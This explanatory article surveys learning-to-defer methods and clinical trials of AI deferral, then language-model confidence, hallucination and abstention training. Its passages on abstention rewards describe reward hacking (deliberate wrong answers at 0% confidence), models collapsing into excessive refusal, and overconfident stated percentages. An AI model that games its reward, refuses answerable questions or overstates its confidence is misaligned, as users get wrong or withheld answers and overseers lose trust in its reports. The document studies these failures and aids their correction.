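When outputs must add up to one, a sum of this form is lowest if each output is proportional to its weight. The weights total 1.8, so the ideal outputs are

q_1 = 0.7/1.8 = 0.39, q_2 = 0.3/1.8 = 0.17, q_d = 0.8/1.8 = 0.44.

The "defer" output is correctly the largest, because 0.8 is greater than 0.7. In general, each ideal class output is the class probability divided by 1 + e, and the ideal "defer" output is e/(1 + e). Dividing every value by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the decision always matches the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag call a surrogate with this property consistent.

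However, the outputs are misleading as confidence scores. A recipient who read 0.39 as confidence in the first class would think that class was probably wrong, when it has a 70% chance of being right. The score also depends on the expert. With an expert who is right only half the time, the same case gives 0.47, 0.20 and 0.33. The model now answers instead of deferring, but 0.47 still understates the true probability of 0.7. A hospital that replaced its expert and retrained the model would see different scores for identical scans.

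Anyone who has all three outputs can recover the true values. Dividing a class output by 1 − q_d gives the class probability, here 0.389/0.556 = 0.70. Dividing q_d by 1 − q_d gives the expert's chance of being right, 0.444/0.556 = 0.80. A program that receives only the winning class and its score can't do either calculation.

### Probabilities above one

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, traced a flaw in the recovery formula to the softmax. An ideal "defer" output never exceeds 0.5, because e, the expert's chance of being right, is at most 1. But the softmax doesn't enforce that limit, so a trained network can produce a "defer" output of 0.6, from which the formula calculates a 150% chance that the expert is right.

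Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who labeled small photographs with 75% accuracy on five of the ten categories and 20% on the other five. The formula estimated the expert's probability of being correct at above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding those values down to 1 left an average calibration error of 7.58% and made the expert look infallible on many images that the expert could easily get wrong.

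Their alternative, called one-vs-all, treats each output as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. The first output estimates whether the case belongs to class 1, the second whether it belongs to class 2, and the third whether the expert will be right. The model converts each raw score g to 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs no longer have to add up to a fixed total. For the case above, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. The model still defers when the third output is the largest, and the new loss is also consistent.

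In the same simulation, the calibration error fell to 3.01%. Accuracy on hate speech, galaxy images and skin lesions was similar to or better than with the softmax. However, the class outputs need not add up to one, so Verma and Nalisnick treat only the largest as a probability. Their experts were also simulated. The "dermatologist" was a second neural network that also received details such as the patient's age, and it was right 74% of the time.

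### Training the two parts together

A simpler method is to train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence on each new case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, this also produces the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the expert is always right on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only draw one straight line between the classes. A classifier trained alone has to fit both groups and separates the classes well in neither, whereas one trained alongside the expert can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

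A model that specializes in this way may perform very poorly on the cases it was meant to hand over. If a hospital uses the model's own answer for a deferred case when no doctor is free, it could be relying on the model for the kind of case that training gave little weight.

Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it assumes the developer can search over every possible function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) instead examine whether minimizing the loss finds a model that forms an error-free team with the expert when the developer's limited family of models contains one. They note that neither the softmax loss nor the one-vs-all loss guarantees this, and they construct losses that do for settings with several experts.

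### Several experts, limited time and advice

With several experts, the model also has to choose which one gets each case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) adds one "defer" output per expert and lets each expert's cost include both errors and a fee for use. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong on a scan. A general radiologist has a 20% chance and a fee worth 0.02 of an error, while a chest specialist has a 5% chance and a fee worth 0.20. The expected costs are 0.30 for the model, 0.22 for the general radiologist and 0.25 for the specialist, so the scan goes to the general radiologist even though the specialist is more likely to get it right.

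Adding experts makes the softmax outputs harder to interpret. The divisor becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right, so with three experts who are each right 80% of the time, a class probability of 0.7 appears as 0.21. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) proves that miscalibration spreads from one expert's estimate to another's under the softmax loss but not under the one-vs-all loss, though it reports trade-offs in practice. It also uses conformal prediction to choose a group of experts to consult.

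Experts have limited time, so a hospital can set a penalty for each deferral and raise it until the workload fits. In the table of four scans, the expert's advantage is 0.04 on scan A and 0.10 on scan B, so a penalty of 0.05 keeps A with the model and sends only B to the expert. The doctor who receives B still can't tell whether the model deferred because the case was hard or because the doctor is good at such cases. When the department gets busy and the penalty rises, the model may also keep a scan that it would otherwise have deferred.

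Collecting the training data also takes experts' time, because the standard method needs every expert's answer on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that queries at most one expert per case, and is more likely to query that expert when the routing rules still under consideration disagree about them. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

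An expert's accuracy also depends on the information sent with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system to choose both the expert and the extra information to send, such as retrieved documents, before it has seen that information. The best choice is the pair with the lowest total of expected error and fees. Say a generalist has a 20% chance of error alone and 8% with the patient's earlier scans, which carry a retrieval fee of 0.05. A specialist has a 10% chance of error with or without the scans, and a fee of 0.05. The total is 0.13 for the generalist with the scans and 0.15 for the specialist alone, so the generalist gets the case. If no scans were available, the specialist would be the better choice.

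Training such a system is difficult because a natural training loss can make it pick the wrong expert. It multiplies one loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the advice. Suppose the first expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has an expected loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. However, one version of the training loss scores each expert by 2 × √(expected loss without advice × expected loss with advice). The scores are 0.60 and 0.40, so the system picks the second expert, whose score is lower. The first expert scores worse only because of its high expected loss with advice, an option nobody would use.

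Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating each option's error rate from a reference expert whose unaided answer is known for every training case. Cases with missing advice can then still contribute to training. For example, if the reference expert fails on 20% of cases, and an option fails on 60% of those and 10% of the rest, the option's error rate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 20%. In their tests on two datasets, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee.

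### Experts who change during the day

The rule so far treats e as fixed for a given case, but e can change as people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

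Mou and colleagues let e vary with time. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of being right on a scan, and the radiologist has an 80% chance at 9 a.m. and a 72% chance at noon. The model should defer at 9 a.m. and answer at noon, even though neither the scan nor the model's confidence has changed. Their network estimates the expert's current reliability from how it typically changes over a session and whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known result.

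They tested this on photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. The team's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned daily pattern, and removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. A chest X-ray test also showed gains, but Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the drift in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart.

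The system receives the expert's answers only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a radiologist who appears tired, it gets no data showing that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check. They also warn that an employer could use the record of an expert's mistakes to monitor staff. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the related problem of experts who are sometimes unavailable. In its simulations, an expert's accuracy can drift between perfect and random.

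### CoDoC

Hospitals often buy diagnostic software that they can't retrain. Google's CoDoC system works with such models (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). It receives only the diagnostic model's score for an image. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to clinicians in the range of scores where they did better.

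Few past cases involve disease. The UK training set had 12,169 mammogram cases but only 243 cancers, and many different ranges can look equally good on so few cancers. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighboring scores before it chooses a range.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on mammograms from 25,856 UK women and traced cancers among them over 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of those cancers that a reading detected.

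| Reading method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The model would have decided most cases without clinicians, reducing their workload by 66%. The headline result was 25% fewer false alarms than two readers at the same detection rate. The rounded figures in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

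CoDoC works only if clinicians and the model make mistakes at different scores. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial products. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the score could have significantly improved the results.

When CoDoC deferred a case in these tests, the researchers used the decision readers had made years earlier instead of sending the case to a clinician. Google DeepMind (2023) therefore described the settings as hypothetical. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later study of the same idea, reports 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments in staging liver scarring. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, another later study, a model that deferred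 when unsure about a severe lung condition reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for a physician alone and 84.7% for the model alone. The uncertainty ranges for 86.9% and 84.7% overlap widely, so the advantage of deferring over full automation may be due to chance.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest clinical evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, but it tested a different kind of routing. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software gave each exam a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

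A person therefore read every exam, and the software never made a decision by itself. It sent exams for extra reading because of a high risk of cancer rather than low confidence. The radiologists saw the score and, on exams scored 8 to 10, could also see marks on suspicious areas. For the 1% of exams with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial can't separate the effect of the routing from the effects of the scores, marks and instructions.

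An interim analysis of about 80,000 women counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a reduction of 44.3%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results for 105,915 women:

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
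| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise their rate by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its goal but did not establish a reduction. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* nevertheless presented a reduction as fact.

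The gain in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it doesn't necessarily mean that screening caught more harmful cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if some of them would never have caused harm. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* mentions an earlier analysis that found 29% more cancers detected with AI. But Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity held for invasive cancers and not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are less likely to be dangerous.

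The trial is good evidence that a risk score can decide which exams need a second radiologist, but it doesn't directly support letting a model clear exams without anyone reading them. Most of CoDoC's savings would come from exams cleared that way.

### Whether experts do as well on deferred cases

Most of these methods estimate e only from answers that experts gave before deferral began. They assume that an expert who receives only the deferred cases will be just as accurate on them. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behavior among the conditions its analysis does not cover.

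*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives reason to doubt the assumption. It compares two readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The first was done during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the second in a study where readers saw only this set. All figures are for double reading after discussion.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct overall |
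|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% | 80% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| Reader study, with AI support | 75% | 86% | 80% |

Readers in the study caught many more of the cancers but raised false alarms on a third of the healthy women. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the change. The higher share of cancers is a likely cause, though the readers also knew that no patient's care depended on their answers.

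A shift of this size could change whether a model should defer. Suppose the model is right 77% of the time on a group of such exams, and the readers' record in ordinary screening suggests they are right 80% of the time. On those figures, the model should defer. But if deferral gave the readers a list with many more cancers and their accuracy fell to 74%, the model should have answered. The effect on patients would depend on whether the errors were missed cancers or false alarms, since the readers in the study missed fewer cancers.

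A milder concentration of cancers in the exams people read may do little harm. In the Swedish trial, the exams scored 10, roughly 4,000 of them, went to a separate list. Even if that list had contained all 244 cancers found in the interim analysis, cancers would have made up only about 6% of it, compared with 50% in the reader study. Specificity across the whole trial was the same with and without AI, although a small drop among the exams scored 10 might not show up in that figure.

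A hospital that is using a deferral system can test the assumption by recording the estimate of e for each deferred case and comparing these estimates with how often the expert is right, though for cancer screening the answer may take years. Sending the expert a few randomly chosen cases that the model would have kept would show how the expert performs on those too, and would make the list closer to ordinary work.

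## How language models estimate confidence and decline to answer

A classifier produces a probability for every class on a fixed list, which its designers can use as an initial confidence score. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can write the same answer in many forms, such as "40 mg" and "forty milligrams". No single number inside the model gives the probability that this dose is right. Developers have four main ways to get a confidence score from a language model, and each needs a different kind of access to the model.

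### Four sources of confidence

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation comes from the model's token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a developer can average the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 would score 0.88. This method requires the token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't return.

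The score measures how predictable the wording was, which can be a poor guide to whether the answer is true. A model might give "40 mg" a probability of 0.35 and "forty milligrams" 0.25, so a score based on either phrase would understate the 0.60 it gives to that dose. For models that reason in writing before answering, the score instead overstates confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model has usually settled on an answer during the reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer are nearly certain even when the reasoning was wrong.

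Anyone who can ask the same question repeatedly can measure how well the answers agree. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so their answers vary. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures this variation while ignoring differences in wording. Suppose a hospital's software asks ten times for the maximum daily dose of a drug and gets ten differently worded answers. A second model groups them by meaning: six mean 40 mg, three mean 20 mg and one means 80 mg. If p_k is the share of answers with meaning k, the semantic entropy is

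−Σ p_k ln p_k = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10 = 2.30 if each had a different one. Without grouping by meaning, these ten answers would have scored 2.30 and looked like pure guesswork.

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the second model can group them wrongly. Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem. A model that has learned the wrong dose may give it in all ten samples, which results in a semantic entropy of 0.

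The simplest method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. But that percentage is itself generated text and may have little to do with accuracy. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models which of four objects was inside a red box. In the densest fog, accuracy fell to between 24% and 31%, about what guessing would achieve. The four models that gave usable percentages still reported average confidence of between 61% and 100%, and their token probabilities averaged 0.68 to 0.84. In a follow-up with two of the models, asking for a low number when the image was unclear didn't bring the percentages down to match the accuracy.

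The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) to predict whether an answer is right. To build one, the developer needs access to those activations and a set of past answers marked right or wrong. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, note that activations mix many signals, so it is hard to tell which ones a probe is using, and that the probe may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. They found thresholds on token probabilities similarly brittle.

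Damani and colleagues compared several of these scores on one model. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

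| Score | Calibration error, familiar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Second language model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The model was right on 63% of the familiar questions, so its stated percentages scored the same as claiming 100% every time would have. Token probabilities were far too high but ranked the familiar answers best, so a correction that preserves their order could make them quite useful. The probe, with an AUROC of 0.55, barely separated right answers from wrong ones. It did little more than give every answer roughly the average accuracy on familiar questions, much like the constant score of 0.908 in the scan example, and that average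 was wrong for unfamiliar questions.

### Why training can reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can learn them only from text that states them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof treats the model as a classifier that accepts any statement it gives a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, and no classifier can tell true birthdays from false ones without having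 seen them in training.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" about such facts. But developers judge models by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance, scores better on average than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

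A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

Confidence thresholds (t) of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require wrong-answer penalties (L) of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.) Answering only above the threshold is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, so the loss from a refusal is 1/(1 + L) = 1 − t times the loss from a wrong answer.

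Results for two of OpenAI's 2025 models, reported in the company's *Why language models hallucinate*, show how much the penalty matters. The last three columns give points per 100 questions, assuming the models' answers stay the same.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
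| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing tests. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline more often when the penalty is high. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, on 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

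Kalai and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. For the drug dose above, two answers would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the model would decline 54% of the time. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, the remedy improved every model's score.

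The arithmetic shows that ordinary tests favor guessing, but not how much hallucination results. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules to find out. Experiments with reinforcement learning come closer to measuring that effect.

### Rewards for abstention and calibration

In the usual form of this training, a model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the model shifts toward the answers that scored above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero when the reward had one value for right answers and another for everything else. Under that reward, an abstention and a wrong answer score the same, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. The model continued to abstain when the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

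The three-way reward can also make a model decline too often. Suppose a model early in training tries a hard question four times, gets it wrong three times and declines once. The rewards average −0.75, so the refusal scores well above average and becomes more likely. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups of attempts like this can dominate early training and push a model into declining before it has found the right answers. When all the attempts at a question are refusals, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing more from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its analysis of such collapses as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The reward for declining therefore needs careful tuning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards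 significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

Another approach is to have the model always answer, state its confidence, and earn a reward for both. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

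y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the slope of its expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q). The expected reward is therefore highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

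The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may exploit this. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, creates a similar problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Doubling the weight of the Brier term would also reward deliberate errors, since an answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is again less than 0.

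On the HotpotQA questions, RLCR reduced the calibration error of the stated percentage from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the gain came from the reward. An ordinarily trained model that analyzed its own uncertainty before stating a percentage had an error of 0.34, while a model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

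The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On the six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinarily trained model but still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so those confidence levels added up to more than 100%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects this reward to the penalties above. Suppose a program uses an answer only if the stated confidence q is at least t, and scores it y − t. This is the score from the penalty t/(1 − t) multiplied by 1 − t, so it favors the same decisions. Adding up these scores over every t from 0 to 1 gives

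∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2.

Doubling this gives 2qy − q², which equals y − (q − y)² because y is either 0 or 1. The Brier reward therefore trains a model to perform well across all thresholds, with equal weight on each. A hospital that acts only on answers above 95% confidence uses a twentieth of that range, and good average performance does not guarantee good performance in that part.

Several later papers address weaknesses in RLCR. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with 0% confidence, which may make training unstable, and proposes a reward that is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that improving accuracy can conflict with improving calibration, so it trains the two separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

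Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that if a model almost always states more than 90% confidence, training has few examples of "50%" to reward. This may explain a failure in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), where 437 steps of similar reinforcement learning left average stated confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Training the same model directly on examples reduced its calibration error to 0.031. The failed runs had received little tuning, so they show only that RLCR doesn't work automatically.

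### Refusals and wrong answers in current models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a regularly updated test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident.

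The test reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the penalty of 1 from the previous section, which suits a recipient who wants answers only above 50% confidence. It also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it refused and the few it answered partly correctly. A model with 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate fails to answer 32 questions in 100 correctly. Of those, it answers 0.70 × 32 ≈ 22 wrongly and refuses about 10. About a quarter of the answers it gives are therefore wrong, and someone who read the 70% as an error rate would think the model far worse than it is.

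In early December 2026, the most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its Max setting, which answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

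The table converts several results into answers per 100 questions. The two middle rows are from the 2025 version, which uses a different set of questions, and the last row is a hypothetical model with a 4% hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
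| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Invented cautious model | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 4% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than Claude Fable 5.2 but gave more wrong answers, because it had much less knowledge. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it can't answer correctly, but readers need to know how many of its answers are wrong.

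The choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and the invented cautious model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer loses L points, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and the cautious model scores 50 − 2L, so Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher until L reaches 2.9. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 74%. Someone who wants a stricter threshold should prefer the cautious model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

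The best net score on the test has risen from 4.8 at its launch in November 2025 to 67. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by declining every question. The rise doesn't come from easier questions, because Artificial Analysis has since removed those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

Artificial Analysis (2026) uses stated probabilities more directly in the second version of its Decision Index, released on November 8. The index covers models that choose among options and report a probability, which a program uses to decide whether to act or pass the case on. Each question scores

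50 × (1 + y − (q − y)²),

where q is the probability of the chosen answer. This is the RLCR reward on a scale from 0 to 100. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5, while at 60% the scores are 92 and 32.

Scoring confidence as well as accuracy changes how models compare. On a test that requires 15 correct answers about each document, Clef passed 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24%, but both had the same score because Celeris's probabilities were better. Frequent refusals can also improve a score in unintended ways. Part of the index measures whether models give the same answer to equivalent questions, and Mammoth 27B did so on 99% of them, partly because it confidently chose "I don't know" for many questions however they were worded. A recipient could mistake that consistency for reliable knowledge.

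### Whether an abstention reflects real doubt

A model may also decline to answer because of how the question is asked. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models whether the conclusions of 1,000 logic problems were true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the questions the models had answered "Unknown". The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

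Ling and colleagues conclude that such abstention is often an imitation of caution. But a score of 66% on true-or-false questions also leaves room for a lot of real doubt. If a model knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66,

so k = 0.32. On this simple reading, about a third of the abstentions hid an answer that the model could work out, and the rest were cases where it would only have guessed. Declining a question with a 66% chance of success is also sensible if a wrong answer costs more than about 2 points. The prompt gave no penalty, so the models had no way to know which policy the researchers wanted.

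Other results support the idea that the extra option itself has an effect. A separate language model judged that the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion in 40.6% of abstentions, even though the final answer was "Unknown". Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The model may have been using any available option to express real doubt, but the results also show that the option's literal meaning mattered little.

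Adding an "Unknown" option mostly affected answers to true-or-false questions and had little effect on multiple-choice questions with four answers. The effect was also much weaker in the larger versions of one family of models. The models chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so their abstentions still carried some information.

Wording mattered more in Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment, which gave models an extra option to decline, phrased either as "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or as "I don't know". In thick fog, where Qwen3-VL-2B identified only 38% of objects correctly, it declined 85% of questions with the first wording and 53% with the second. In the same fog, two other models declined almost equally often with either wording. A fourth model, SmolVLM2, chose the first wording for 96% of clear photographs, although it could identify 85%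 of the objects in them.

Changing the question had an even larger effect. When Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the boxed object was a bicycle, the four models other than SmolVLM2 almost never declined, even in fog so dense that their accuracy was no better than chance. Instead, they answered "No" to nearly everything. A developer who tested abstention only on the four-way questions would have badly overestimated how often these models would decline a yes-or-no question. The Decision Index now uses ten wordings of "I don't know" in two of its tests, which makes its results less dependent on a single phrase.

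A model can also express doubt and answer anyway. Xie and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reasoning models wrote that a problem lacked essential information and then gave a definite answer. To prevent this, they use a program that checks the reasoning for 102 expressions such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, the program divides the number of these expressions by the number of tokens so far and stops the model if the result exceeds a threshold. It can then return "I don't know" or ask the user for the missing information.

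One version uses conformal prediction to set the cut-off from the highest density of doubtful expressions that the model reaches on each of a set of well-posed problems. This limits the chance of interrupting the model on a new, similar problem to a level the developer chooses, such as 5%. The method requires access to the model's reasoning, but not to its probabilities or activations, and it needs no examples of flawed questions.

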